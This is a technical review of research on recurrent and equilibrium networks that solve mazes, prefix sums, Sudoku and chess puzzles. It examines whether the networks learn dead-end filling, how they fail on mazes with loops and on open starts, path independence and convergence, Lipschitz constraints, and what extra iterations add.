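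### The same order in a different network

NeuralSolver, a network with a different design, lets us see the state itself. Its repeated block is a convolutional LSTM, a layer whose learned gates control how much of each stored value to keep and how much to replace. Like DT-Net, it receives the maze picture at every iteration, but it trains without a progressive loss. On the standard task it has 53,000 parameters, about a fifteenth as many as DT-Net, and all ten trained networks solved every 59×59 test maze.

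The network also learned a task with much less guidance. It had to name only the first move from the start (up, down, left or right) instead of labelling the path, and the training labels didn't show the rest of the route. After training on pictures 7 to 15 pixels across, it chose correctly in every test maze at 129 pixels and in all 100 at 512 pixels.

To see what the block was doing, they compared the state at each iteration with the final state and coloured the places that still differed. The dead ends settled first, and the settled region grew inward from them. In one picture 35 pixels across, only places on the path from start to goal were still changing by iteration 90. They describe this as a parallel algorithm that begins at the dead ends.

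In a second example, a maze 61 pixels across, the network gave the right move before its state had singled out the whole path. Dead-end filling would explain that too. Once the rule has filled every wrong corridor leading away from the start, the start has only one open neighbour, which is the next move, even if dead ends elsewhere in the maze are still unfilled.

These are again a few pictures, and the same objection about locality applies to them as to the earlier sequence. They also show that the inward order appears in the stored state as well as in the readout, and that it does not depend on DT-Net's particular block, the progressive loss, or labels that show the path. The setups all have perfect mazes, a small window and a block that runs repeatedly.

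### Moving the goal and swapping the state

Bansal and colleagues tested the rule more directly by changing the maze during a run. They ran networks on 13×13 mazes for 50 iterations, enough to solve them, and then moved the goal two steps closer to the start. Networks with recall corrected their answers within very few iterations.

Dead-end filling predicts this. If the goal in the small maze moves from G to b, the old goal becomes an ordinary square with one open neighbour. The rule fills it in the next round and c in the round after that, leaving the path S–a–b. Shortening a path only requires more filling. But if the goal moved to e instead, the network would have to reopen d and e, which it had already filled, and the textbook rule has no step for reopening squares.

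Another of their experiments did require reopening squares. They replaced the network's state with the one it had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze, but kept feeding in the original picture. Many squares on the correct path would then carry marks from a maze where they were walls or dead ends. In two milder tests, they added random noise to the state or set it to zero near the start of the run. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution for networks with recall, with the best accuracy in brackets.

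| Change to the state | Recall only | Recall and progressive loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5 (100%) | 22.1 (100%) |
| Noise added | 35.7 (100%) | 25.1 (100%) |
| Set to zero | 35.0 (96%) | 22.5 (100%) |
| Taken from another maze | 33.9 (97%) | 28.8 (100%) |

Networks without recall solved nothing after any of these changes. A network with both remedies needed almost no extra time after its state was set to zero, which shows that it could rebuild whatever it needed from the picture. When given the other maze's state, it needed about seven extra iterations, so misleading marks are evidently worse than none, but the network can remove them.

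Textbook dead-end filling could not have recovered, because it never reopens a square. Even a version that recomputed each square from its neighbours in every round would not recover. Suppose the old state has wrongly filled a, b and c in the small maze. Square a then has only one open neighbour, S, so the rule would count it as a dead end and keep it filled. Square c would stay filled for the same reason, and the start and goal would remain cut off however long the rule ran.

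DT-Net must therefore be able to restore squares to the path as well as remove them. A positive signal spreading from the start and the goal would do this if it could overwrite old marks. The FAR AI analysis added such a signal to the textbook rule, and the state-swapping result supports this addition better than the pictures that suggested it.

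## Mazes with loops: where the learned rule fails

Dead-end filling works only if every wrong turning leads to a dead end, and a loop has none. The small maze from the previous section has the path S–a–b–c–G and the side branches b–d–e and c–f. Opening a short passage between e and f gives each of them a second open neighbour, and every square in the passage also has two. No square except S and G then has only one open neighbour, so the first round of filling changes nothing and the rule returns the whole maze as its answer.

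The shortest route is still S–a–b–c–G, but finding it now means comparing the single step from b to c with the route through d, e, the passage and f. Dead-end filling keeps only one bit per square, so it can't store the length of a route.

Dead-end filling fails on every connected maze that contains a loop, even if the loop doesn't touch the path. If e led into a closed ring of squares, the ring would stay open. So would d and e, since each would have an open neighbour on both sides.

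### Size, start and loops

Earlier tests had made the mazes larger but left everything else as in training. Knutson and colleagues used a maze generator with separate settings for size, start square and loops. The start could be limited to dead ends, as in training, or could be any lattice square except the goal and the squares next to it. After carving a perfect maze, the generator opened each remaining wall between neighbouring lattice squares with probability $p$, a setting called percolation. Each opening created a loop, because a route already joined the squares on either side.

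A 9×9 maze has 40 pairs of neighbouring lattice squares. The perfect maze joins 24 of them, which leaves 16 walls that percolation can open. An $n \times n$ maze has $((n-1)/2)^2$ such walls, so the probability that it contains at least one loop is

$$1 - (1-p)^{((n-1)/2)^2}.$$

| Percolation | 9×9 mazes with a loop | 29×29 mazes with a loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 86% |
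| 0.04 | 48% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 81% | over 99.9% |

At the same percolation, a larger maze has many more loops, so maze size and the number of loops are not quite independent. This matters for the retraining results below.

### What loops do to DT-Net

DT-Net's accuracy fell rapidly as soon as percolation rose above zero. In the first version of the paper, from October 2024, Knutson and colleagues report that both DT-Net and PI-Net failed on any maze with a loop because they always left loops in their answers. If that holds without exception, accuracy on 9×9 mazes equals the share of mazes without a loop, which is about 52% at a percolation of 0.04, the highest value in that test.

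Running the networks for more than 30 iterations did not change their outputs. This is expected from dead-end filling, which removes nothing more once every remaining square has two open neighbours. Extra iterations help on a large perfect maze because they give the rule time to finish, but here the rule has already finished with the wrong answer.

The loop results also suggest that DT-Net is closer to the textbook rule than to the painted version from the FAR AI analysis, *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. In the painted version, a junction waits for paint from all but one of its corridors, and the analysis notes that this wait is guaranteed to end only because the maze is a tree. With e joined to f, positive paint reaches b from one side and c from the other, but both junctions then wait forever and the rest of the loop stays unpainted. DT-Net nevertheless marks loops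 as part of the path, so it seems to count squares as path until they are ruled out, as the textbook rule does.

It is debatable whether this failure counts against the network. Knutson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that loops may make the task ill-posed. The network was trained to find the only path from start to goal, but a maze with a loop may have several. A person might decide to look for the shortest path, or for any path, but the training data give no basis for either choice.

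This defence doesn't cover loops that lie off the path. When the ring hangs from e, only one route from S to G visits no square twice, so the trained task still has a definite answer. Dead-end filling gets it wrong. If the two networks failed on every maze with a loop, they failed on these too, and ambiguity in the task cannot be the whole explanation.

### An open start

The stronger evidence against the dead-end-filling reading comes from perfect mazes. If the start in the original small maze, without the passage, moves from S to b, which has three open neighbours, S becomes an ordinary dead end. The first round fills S, e and f, and the second fills a and d, leaving the path b–c–G. The rule never fills the start, so the number of neighbours the start has makes no difference.

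When the start could fall anywhere, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. With 100 mazes per size, these figures are uncertain by about four and two points. They also understate the effect of starting outside a dead end, since some of the random starts were still dead ends. When Knutson and colleagues sorted the mazes by the number of open squares next to the start, accuracy fell steadily from 1.0 with one open square to its lowest value with four.

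Running the networks for longer did not correct these answers either. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures. Some answers were wrong by only one or two pixels, and others lacked large parts of the path. They note that the mistakes in the examples they show were often in the start square or right next to it.

The share of failures also stayed about the same as the mazes grew, which suggests that most failures begin at the start square. Every maze has one start square, and the squares around it look much the same at any size. A general fault in how the network handles corridors and junctions would cause more failures in larger mazes, which have more of both.

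The small errors near the start plausibly come from the training data. Every start in training had exactly one open neighbour, which was always on the path, so a network could learn to mark every open square beside the start as path without being penalized. At a start with three open neighbours, this rule would mark two wrong squares. It would not explain answers that lack large parts of the path.

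On mazes with loops, PI-Net matched dead-end filling less closely than DT-Net did, but it did much better than DT-Net on open starts, where dead-end filling makes no mistakes. Both networks learned from the same 50,000 mazes, so training on those mazes does not force a network to rely as heavily on a dead-end start as DT-Net does. With only one trained copy of each network, we cannot tell whether the difference comes from the training method or from chance.

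### Retraining with a few loops

If DT-Net fails on mazes with loops because its training mazes had none, training it on mazes with loops should help. Knutson and colleagues trained new networks on 9×9 mazes at percolations of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, using 90,000 mazes each time. They retrained DT-Net but replaced PI-Net with IT-Net, a simpler network of the same general kind, because PI-Net's training code was hard to adapt. They then tested every network on 1,000 mazes for each combination of maze size and percolation.

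Training on mazes with a percolation of 0.01 was enough to raise overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. By the formula above, only about 13,000 of the 90,000 training mazes would have had a loop. Knutson and colleagues found part of the gain unsurprising, because most of the test mazes had loops and the new training mazes resembled them more, but they did not expect such a small change to raise accuracy so much.

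In the thesis *Generalizing with neural networks on mazes*, Knutson (2025) interprets the jump as a sign that the network had switched to emulating a different algorithm. The later paper calls it only a possible sign of a switch and describes the new emulation as approximate. As training percolation rose, the networks became more accurate overall but worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. They also became less consistent in the kind of answer they gave, and Knutson and colleagues could not match these answers to any known algorithm.

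Accuracy drops on larger mazes partly because they have more loops. At a percolation of 0.01, a 9×9 maze has 0.16 extra openings on average and a 29×29 maze has about two. A network that handles most but not all loops correctly will fail more often on the larger maze, even if it is no worse at each loop.

The jump could also come from a much smaller change than learning a new algorithm. The smallest loop in these mazes has eight open squares around one closed square, and a network could learn to recognize this pattern and cut the loop at a suitable place. Longer loops need the general comparison of lengths. According to *Performative Thinking?* (2025), randomized depth-first search, which carves the mazes, tends to produce few branches and many long corridors. Opening a wall between two long corridors can create a very long loop, and larger mazes have room for longer ones. A network that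 had learned to cut only short loops would therefore do well at the trained size and worse beyond it, as the retrained networks did. Sorting the test mazes by the length of their longest loop would test this explanation.

Among the networks trained at zero percolation, DT-Net solved larger perfect mazes without error, but IT-Net did best on mazes with loops, even though its training mazes had none. So training on perfect mazes does not always produce a network that handles loops the way dead-end filling does.

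### What it takes to handle a loop

A much smaller model shows how easily training on perfect mazes leads to dead-end filling, and what that rule lacks. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 parameters on 1,000 mazes of 30×30 squares, each with a unique path. Every open square is either on or off, and the parameters assign penalties to the values of a square and its eight neighbours. To solve a maze, the model starts with every open square on, then repeatedly switches a square whose other state would give a lower penalty, until no such square is left.

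The model learned to fill dead ends without being given that rule. Training only compared correct solutions with copies in which one square had changed, yet each switch turned off one dead end. The model solved all 1,000 test mazes but none in another set, where the mazes have loops.

Hoover and colleagues then added a layer that stores one number $z_i$ for each open square and settles before the filling begins. Its update is local:

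$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{j} z_j + g_i\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the open squares beside $i$, $g_i$ is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and $m$ is a learned number greater than 4. A square $d$ steps from the goal first receives a value above zero after $d+1$ updates, and the settled values shrink with distance from the goal. Each square can then point to the neighbour with the most favourable value. These pointers form a tree rooted at the goal, which has no loops, so filling works again. With 29 parameters in all, the extended model solved 999 of 1,000 looped mazes in each of three training runs.

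A local rule can therefore handle loops if it can store distances. Hoover and colleagues knew the task required distances, so they built in storage for them. DT-Net's state is large enough to store a distance, but it was trained on perfect mazes, which can be solved without computing one.

### Did DT-Net learn an algorithm?

Bansal and colleagues presented their networks as synthesizing algorithms. Knutson and colleagues conclude that this is "partially" true of DT-Net and find no clear case among the other networks they trained. In a summary posted in January 2026, they say only that one network "may have learned" a dead-end filling heuristic.

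Part of the disagreement is about which mazes should count, and Knutson and colleagues list the choice of reasonable test mazes as an unsettled question. Dead-end filling is a correct algorithm for perfect mazes, so a network that followed it exactly would have learned a correct algorithm, and would fail on loops only because the algorithm does. But dead-end filling can handle an open start, so DT-Net's failures there show that its rule is not exactly dead-end filling, even though the two agreed on 98.8% of mazes in the earlier comparison.

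The network's steps do not exactly match those of dead-end filling either. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the released maze network of Bansal and colleagues by freezing each pixel's state once its answer had arrived, while the other pixels kept updating. The network then solved none of 32 mazes, but it solved all 32 when each pixel was frozen four iterations later. In textbook filling, an early freeze would do no harm, because a filled square never changes again and its neighbours' updates depend only on whether it is filled. In DT-Net, a pixel's state must keep changing after the answer can be read from it, in some way that other pixels depend on. DT-Net could still clear dead ends in the same general order, but not by setting one permanent bit per square.

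Knutson and colleagues ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. The 18-parameter model makes this plausible for loops, since filling fits perfect mazes and is very simple to express. Simplicity explains the open starts less well. A rule that always leaves the start alone seems simpler than one that works only when the start has one neighbour, though the rule that is simplest to describe may not be the first one gradient descent finds.

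Another possibility is that DT-Net's whole rule depends on features of the training mazes, such as their dead-end starts, long corridors and rare junctions. The present evidence best fits a mixture in which DT-Net fills dead ends over most of the maze but behaves differently near the start. This accounts for the agreement on loops, the errors near the start and the constant failure rate, but not for the answers with large parts of the path missing.

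Perfect mazes from other generators would help to separate these explanations. *Performative Thinking?* describes Kruskal's algorithm, which favours short connections and dead ends, and Wilson's, which samples uniformly from all possible perfect mazes. Dead-end filling solves mazes from both. If the start stays at a dead end, DT-Net should solve them too under the mixture, whereas a rule tied to long corridors should begin to fail.

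A second test would be to swap the start and the goal in mazes that DT-Net already solves. Knutson and colleagues do not mention any restriction on the goal's neighbours in the training data, so many swaps would produce an open start without moving a wall or changing the correct path. Any new errors would have to come from how the network treats the start.

Retraining DT-Net on perfect mazes with open starts would then test the idea that it learns the simplest rule. If only the dead-end starts kept it from learning plain dead-end filling, the retrained network should solve every perfect maze, regardless of how the maze was generated, and still leave every loop in its answers.

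## What happens when the iterations go on

PI-Net learned from the same 9×9 mazes as DT-Net but gets its answer differently. DT-Net applies its block a chosen number of times and reads out whatever state results. PI-Net is an equilibrium network, meaning that its answer comes from a fixed point of the block. For a maze $d$ and a block $T$, the network looks for a state $u^*$ that satisfies

$$u^* = T(u^*, d),$$

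and the readout turns $u^*$ into a path. The number of iterations plays no part in this definition. A larger maze may take longer only because its fixed point takes longer to find.

Repeating the block is one way to find a fixed point. PI-Net instead uses Broyden's method, a general technique for solving equations, to find a state $u$ where $T(u,d) - u$ is zero. The method uses earlier steps to compute the next one. It can be faster than repetition and can find fixed points that repetition would move away from. But the size of each step depends on sums over the whole state, so PI-Net's updates are not strictly local even though its block is.

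Equilibrium networks can also be trained without regard to how they reached the fixed point. If $w$ stands for the parameters, differentiating the equation above gives

$$\frac{du^*}{dw} = \left(I - \frac{\partial T}{\partial u}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial T}{\partial w},$$

with every derivative taken at $u^*$. No earlier state appears in the formula.

### Forgetting the starting point

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) argue that extra iterations help when a network's final behaviour doesn't depend on its starting state. They call this property path independence and illustrate it with two rules. The rule $x \to x+1$ lacks it, because the result always depends on the starting number and the number of steps. The rule $x \to (x+1)/2$ is path independent because each step halves the distance to 1. Starting from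 9 gives 5, 3, 2 and 1.5, and starting from −7 gives −3, −1, 0 and 0.5.

A path-independent network can recover from a bad intermediate state because it reaches the same result from any starting state. It also needs recall, which feeds the problem back in at every iteration. Without recall, the network receives the problem only through its starting state, so a result that didn't depend on that state couldn't depend on the problem either.

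To measure the property, Anil and colleagues run a network on several problems until it settles. They then swap the final states between problems, run the network again, and compare the new final states with the old ones. The score is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Bansal and colleagues had similarly swapped states between mazes, but they checked only whether the answers recovered.

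Two changes to training encourage path independence. The first starts half of the examples from zeros and half from random noise, and the second varies the number of iterations at random. PI-Net was trained with both.

The networks were trained on prefix sums and mazes, with different depths, learning rates and solvers. Those with higher scores were more accurate when run for many iterations. Anil and colleagues then retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks. Either change to training raised both the score and the accuracy, while penalizing networks for reaching similar states from different starts lowered both. These results are better evidence of cause than the correlation alone, although such a penalty might also harm training in other ways.

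With the random starts, some networks trained with only six iterations did poorly after six iterations, even on 32-bit strings, but became nearly perfect when run for longer. Six iterations possibly gave information too little time to cross the string. These networks had learned a rule that worked, even though it never had time to finish during training.

Another test searched for starting states that would make a network give wrong answers. On 13×13 mazes, these states reduced a path-dependent network's accuracy from 87% to zero, while a path-independent one stayed at 100%. The comparison is uneven because the first network ran for 12 iterations, the number at which it was most accurate, while the second had up to 500 in which to recover.

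### One resting state or two

The definition of path independence also allows a limit cycle, a set of states that the network keeps revisiting. Anil and colleagues found mazes on which repeating the block led to a small cycle but still gave the correct answer. Knutson and colleagues then measured how often this happens in PI-Net and DT-Net.

The analysis covers 100 perfect mazes of each size. For each maze, it discards the first 3,000 iterations and uses the next 400 states. Each state contains tens of thousands of numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The analysis describes the shape of the 400 points by placing a small ball around each one and growing all the balls together. As the balls overlap, they merge into clumps, and a ring of them can enclose a hole. Clumps and holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes count as features of the shape, and the rest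 count as noise.

If the network has settled, all 400 points lie in nearly the same place and form one clump without a hole. Two clumps indicate two separate resting places if neither has a hole, and two loops if each has one. The counts ignore the order of the states, so they can't distinguish a network that alternates between two places from one that moved across once. To tell these cases apart, Knutson and colleagues looked at the distance between successive states. In an example with two clumps, this distance stayed constant and well above zero, so the network was jumping back and forth at every iteration.

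The table gives the number of mazes, out of 100, that produced each shape.

| Maze | DT-Net, one point | DT-Net, two points | DT-Net, two loops | DT-Net, other | PI-Net, one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 0 | 6 | 100 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 5 | 7 | 100 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |

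PI-Net always settled to a fixed point, and DT-Net almost never did on mazes larger than those in training. Yet DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, while PI-Net's accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59×59. PI-Net got some of the 69×69 mazes wrong even though it settled on all of them.

DT-Net can alternate between two states and stay correct because many different states produce the same answer when read out. Training scored only the answers, at randomly chosen stopping points, so it did not reward the network for settling into one state. Both states in the cycle had to give the correct path because a run could stop on either. Such a cycle preserves the answer as reliably as a fixed point does, since if a state exactly matches the one two iterations earlier, the same block applied to the same maze will repeat those two states forever. However, a program that stops only when successive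 states are nearly equal would never stop.

PI-Net's errors are harder to interpret because they may come partly from its solver, Broyden's method. Knutson and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how many earlier steps the solver could use. With what appears to be the original limit of 40, PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze, so they raised the limit to 1,000. Even when the solver finds a fixed point, that point may be unstable under repeated application of the block. One could test this by slightly perturbing a wrong fixed point and then running the block without the solver. The error would come from the learned rule if the state returned, and from the solver if it moved to the correct answer.

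### Forcing the state to settle

Bear and colleagues designed their network so that convergence would follow from the mathematics. As described for prefix sums, their block shrinks the distance between any two states. If $K$ is a number below 1, the requirement is

$$\|T(u,d) - T(v,d)\| \leq K\,\|u - v\|.$$

A map with such a bound is called Lipschitz, and $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. Applying the bound to two successive states shows that each step is at most $K$ times as long as the one before. If the current step has length $\delta$, the whole remaining journey is therefore no longer than

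$$\delta + K\delta + K^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-K}.$$

Because this length is finite, the state must approach a single point. A second fixed point can't exist, since the block would leave the distance between the two unchanged instead of shrinking it. The same argument rules out a cycle of two states, since the block would swap them and leave the distance between them unchanged. DT-Net's block therefore can't satisfy this condition.

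The guarantee has a cost for a local rule. Suppose that flipping the first bit of a string changes the result of one application of the block by at most $c$, and that the change needs $n$ iterations to reach the last position. The resting state at the last position can then differ by at most

$$\frac{cK^n}{1-K}.$$

For a 512-bit string, $n$ is about 100. With $K = 0.9$ the bound is $0.0003c$, which leaves almost no trace of the first bit, but with $K = 0.99$ it is $37c$. This is why $K$ is set just below 1. At ten times the length, however, the bound for $K = 0.99$ falls to $0.004c$, and it keeps falling as the string grows. Since the last parity bit always depends on the first input bit, a network with a fixed $K$ must fail on long enough strings unless its readout can detect ever smaller differences.

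Bear and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is also only approximate in practice. They divide each layer's weights by an estimate of how much the layer can stretch its input, and the usual estimate for convolutional layers can be too low. For example, a layer that adds three neighbouring values, each with weight $1/\sqrt{3}$, has an estimated maximum stretch of 1 but multiplies a constant signal by $\sqrt{3}$.

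Even an exact guarantee that the network will come to rest would not ensure that it rests at the right answer. When Bear and colleagues trained their design on 9×9 mazes, it often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones, so they trained it on 17×17 mazes instead. They also adapted it to the travelling salesperson problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities, its tours averaged 6.02 in length, compared with 15.0 for random tours and 3.50 for simply going to the nearest unvisited city each time.

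The constraint can also limit accuracy. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026), an equilibrium network for classifying images matched or beat the unconstrained design when its Lipschitz constant was too large for the guarantee to hold.

### Freezing the finished pixels

DT-Net's cycle shows that its state keeps changing, but some of those changes may not affect the answer. The freezing experiment of Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, tests when a pixel's state can stop changing. They defined the arrival of a pixel's answer as the last iteration at which the answer changed in a normal run. On 9×9 mazes, this took 6.2 iterations on average. They also tried shorter delays and larger mazes.

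| When each pixel freezes | 9×9 mazes solved, of 32 | 33×33 mazes solved, of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 32 | 19 |
| When its answer arrives | 0 | 0 |
| 1 iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| 2 iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| 4 iterations later | 32 | 18 |

The answers were already correct when the network produced them. Saving them outside the network, without changing its state, solved all 32 small mazes.

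The score of zero may overstate the damage. A maze counts as solved only if every pixel is right, and only 2.9% of the frozen pixels changed their answers on 9×9 mazes. A frozen pixel's answer can change because the readout also uses the states of neighbouring pixels. Some pixels may also have frozen before they had done any useful computation. The test freezes a pixel almost at once if the readout marks it as path at every iteration from the first.

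The success after four iterations suggests that the network does not need the alternation to solve the mazes. Pixels freeze at different times, so some would stop on one half of the cycle and some on the other, yet the network still solves the mazes. This inference assumes that the cycle begins early in the run, but Knutson and colleagues measured it only after 3,000 iterations.

Zhou and colleagues found the same delay in looped transformers, which they trained to follow the rules of a small machine through 32 input symbols. Networks trained only on the last answer were always right after 32 iterations, but only 22% of the time after 64. Training on one randomly chosen position per example raised accuracy after 64 iterations to 99.8%. But when each position was frozen as soon as its answer arrived, the last answer was correct only 4% of the time. A network can therefore keep almost all its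 answers while its internal states still need to change.

Their results also suggest that random stopping may be the more useful part of the progressive loss. In the transformers, random stopping with full gradients preserved 97.9% of the answers. When they cut off the gradient from earlier iterations, as the progressive loss requires, two of the three networks never learned the task properly. Random stopping is also one of the two changes that Anil and colleagues used to encourage path independence. However, nobody has run this comparison on DT-Net.

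### More rounds without more input

Viakhirev and colleagues distinguish two kinds of difficulty, more rounds of work and a larger input, and either could explain PI-Net's errors on large mazes. In their reachability task, every graph had 16 nodes, but the longest route the network had to follow grew from 2 steps to 12. Networks that settled solved 92% of problems at the first route length beyond those in training, and their accuracy stayed at that level when they ran for longer.

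To decide whether a network settles, Viakhirev and colleagues measured how quickly nearby states move together or apart as the block repeats. They also changed this behaviour directly by penalising, during training, the length of the last step. On Sudoku grids with more empty cells than any in training, the network trained with this penalty solved 19% at the trained depth and 34% with more iterations. Without the penalty, the states drifted apart and the network solved 3%.

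Settling evidently helped there, but it was not enough. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the connections along rows, columns and boxes in another version, the network settled more strongly than any of the others but solved no puzzles. Settling is not necessary for a correct answer either, since DT-Net solves its mazes without settling to a point.

### When a resting state is a solution

On hard Sudoku puzzles, though, settling can closely track success. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two Tiny Recursive Models, small networks that repeatedly revise a proposed answer, running each on 1,000 puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one model and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the other, so more than two-thirds of each model's apparent failures were runs that had not finished.

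In the first model, the state typically made an unusually large jump at the step that solved the puzzle, then moved much less. Of the 875 puzzles the model solved, it kept the solution throughout on 859, and on the other 16 it lost the solution but recovered it by the end. On the puzzles it never solved, its state kept moving.

These models don't settle the way Bear and colleagues require. After a solution, a small disturbance along the direction the state was moving typically shrank to about a third of its size or less in one step, but a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grew about 27 times. In the first model, later steps reversed even that growth. A network can therefore settle reliably without shrinking every distance between states.

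Reaching a state that no longer changes goes with success in Sudoku but not always in mazes, possibly because Sudoku's rules can expose any wrong answer. A completed grid that breaks no rule in any row, column or box is a solution, so an error always leaves a conflict that could keep the state changing. Errors in prefix sums are also visible locally. But dead-end filling doesn't change a loop left in a maze, so the state could stop changing with the loop still there.

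The explanation can't be complete, since Krishna and colleagues cite studies that found wrong fixed points in this family of models. A fixed point satisfies only the rule the network learned, which may not include all the puzzle's rules. In the extreme case, a network that outputs a blank image for every maze converges and is perfectly path independent.

Researchers also can't tell from convergence alone whether a network searches. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function and the rule $x \to (x+1)/2$ each converge to a single point from any start. Gradient descent is an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but the rule compares no alternatives on the way. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to look at what the network computes before it converges.

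## Chess puzzles: more iterations without a known rule

For prefix sums and perfect mazes, researchers can compare a trained network with a short rule that solves the task exactly. Chess has no known rule of that kind, so it is much harder to tell what a repeated block has learned. The strongest chess programs find moves by searching through possible continuations, so a block that learned to search should do well.

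### Puzzles, moves and ratings

The puzzles come from Lichess, a free chess website. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) describes how Lichess used the chess engine Stockfish to search 200 million games between its users for positions that begin a sequence of uniquely best moves, such as a forced checkmate.

A network receives the position as twelve 8×8 grids, one for each kind of piece on each side, with ones where those pieces stand. The first six grids always show the pieces of the player to move. The grids don't show whether a player can still castle or can make the special pawn capture called en passant. The label is another 8×8 grid, with ones on the squares where the best move starts and ends. An answer counts as correct if the network gives its two highest scores to those two squares.

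The label covers only the first move of the solution, so the network never has to produce the opponent's reply or its own next move. Stockfish found the labels by searching, but a network can learn to score well without searching, by recognizing the kinds of position in which a certain sacrifice usually works.

Each puzzle also has a difficulty rating, which Lichess adjusts as if the puzzle were a player. It gains points when a user fails to solve it and loses points when a user succeeds. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated $R$ solves a puzzle rated $D$ with probability

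$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(D-R)/400}}.$$

A player has an even chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating, and about a 24% chance of solving one rated 200 points higher. Schwarzschild and colleagues sorted the puzzles by rating and trained networks on the 600,000 easiest, all rated below 1,385. They tested the networks on 100,000 puzzles with higher ratings.

### What the extra iterations add

The 2021 networks were trained with 20 to 24 iterations. On new puzzles from the training range of difficulty, the tied networks solved 92% and the untied ones 84%. The tied networks also solved more of the harder puzzles than untied ones of comparable depth, and running them for more iterations raised their accuracy further. Schwarzschild and colleagues call these gains on harder puzzles "modest" compared with those on prefix sums and mazes.

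Bansal and colleagues then added recall and the progressive loss, and trained with at most 30 iterations. The table gives average accuracies. For the harder puzzles, the number in brackets is the iteration at which accuracy peaked.

| Network | Training puzzles | New puzzles, same difficulty | Next 100,000 puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untied, depth of 30 iterations | 96.9% | 83.2% | 61.2% |
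| Tied, neither remedy | 99.98% | 92.9% | 78.8% (32) |
| Tied, progressive loss only | 99.9% | 94.2% | 82.3% (43) |
| Tied, recall only | 99.8% | 94.2% | 82.1% (29) |
| Tied, both | 99.3% | 94.2% | 82.7% (57) |

The two remedies together raised the peak by about four points. Either one alone provided most of that gain, so they evidently fix much the same problem. In longer runs, the network with both kept its accuracy, while the other tied networks declined badly after about 70 iterations.

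Two of the tied networks peaked within two iterations of the training depth, so they gained almost nothing from running longer. The peak at iteration 57 is weak evidence of late improvement, because the highest point on a nearly flat curve can fall almost anywhere. The accuracies *DART* reports for similar networks with recall and the progressive loss differ by only 0.02 points between iterations 40 and 50. With both remedies, then, networks can run for extra iterations without losing accuracy, but they gain little.

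The table also shows that the tied networks did five to seven points worse on new puzzles than on training puzzles of the same difficulty. On 9×9 mazes, the gap was less than a tenth of a point. A complete procedure for these puzzles would work equally well on both sets, so some of the correct answers in chess training must come from memory of particular positions or from learned patterns that happen to fit them.

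The comparison with untied networks is less fair than it looks. Bansal and colleagues say they applied the same 99% cutoff on training accuracy as for mazes, which removed about half of the chess networks. But the untied networks in the table average 96.9%, so some must have fallen below the cutoff.

On puzzles with still higher ratings, recall and the progressive loss continued to help, but Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling that they did not explain. More recent training methods have changed the results little, even on the next 100,000 puzzles. *DART* adds random noise to the labels and trains a second network, called a critic, to distinguish the noisy labels from the main network's answers. The main network learns to match the labels and to get high scores from the critic. Its accuracy peaked at 84.8%, the best result on these puzzles in either paper, but fell to 11.1% by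 iteration 50. Adding the progressive loss prevented the fall but lowered the peak to 83.6%.

### One iteration covers the board

Large mazes need extra iterations partly because of distance, but the two farthest squares on a chessboard are only seven steps apart. By the distance bound from the first section, one iteration lets an output square depend on squares up to eight steps away in the 2021 design and nine with recall, which covers the whole board. Any benefit from further iterations must therefore come from more processing of information that is already within reach.

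More processing could still matter. A queen attacks along a whole line of squares, and a local rule may need seven layers to carry information about the attack across the board. Working out a reply may require carrying information back. With recall, 30 iterations apply 150 layers, enough for information to cross the board 21 times. The networks had enough layers during training to work through several rounds of move and reply, though they may not have used them that way.

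The timing of the answers gives some evidence against it, at least for networks trained without the progressive loss. *DART* tracked such a network, with recall, through 50 iterations on 512 puzzles. The network produced the right move at some point on 84.8% of them but had none right at the last iteration. On average it first found the move at iteration 28 and was correct for only 4.5% of the run, or a little over two iterations per puzzle.

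In the paper's main test of this training method, networks solved 80.8% of puzzles at iteration 30 and less than 1% at iteration 40. If each puzzle stays solved for only two or three iterations, nearly all the correct answers must appear in the same narrow window. A network that worked through each line of play would probably finish short lines earlier than long ones. Here the training schedule, rather than the puzzle, seems to determine when the answer appears. Repeating the measurement on networks trained with the progressive loss would be more informative, because those networks keep their answers in later iterations.

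### From several moves to one

Schwarzschild and colleagues also looked at the output after each iteration. In their main example, Black is to move. After the first iteration, the network gives every square the same confidence, and the outputs look alike through iteration 14. At iteration 15, the rook on d8 and several squares it could move to stand out, as do the queen on e5 and the square h2, where the queen would give check. Over the following iterations, the rook's square begins to stand out more than the others, and then a single destination does too.

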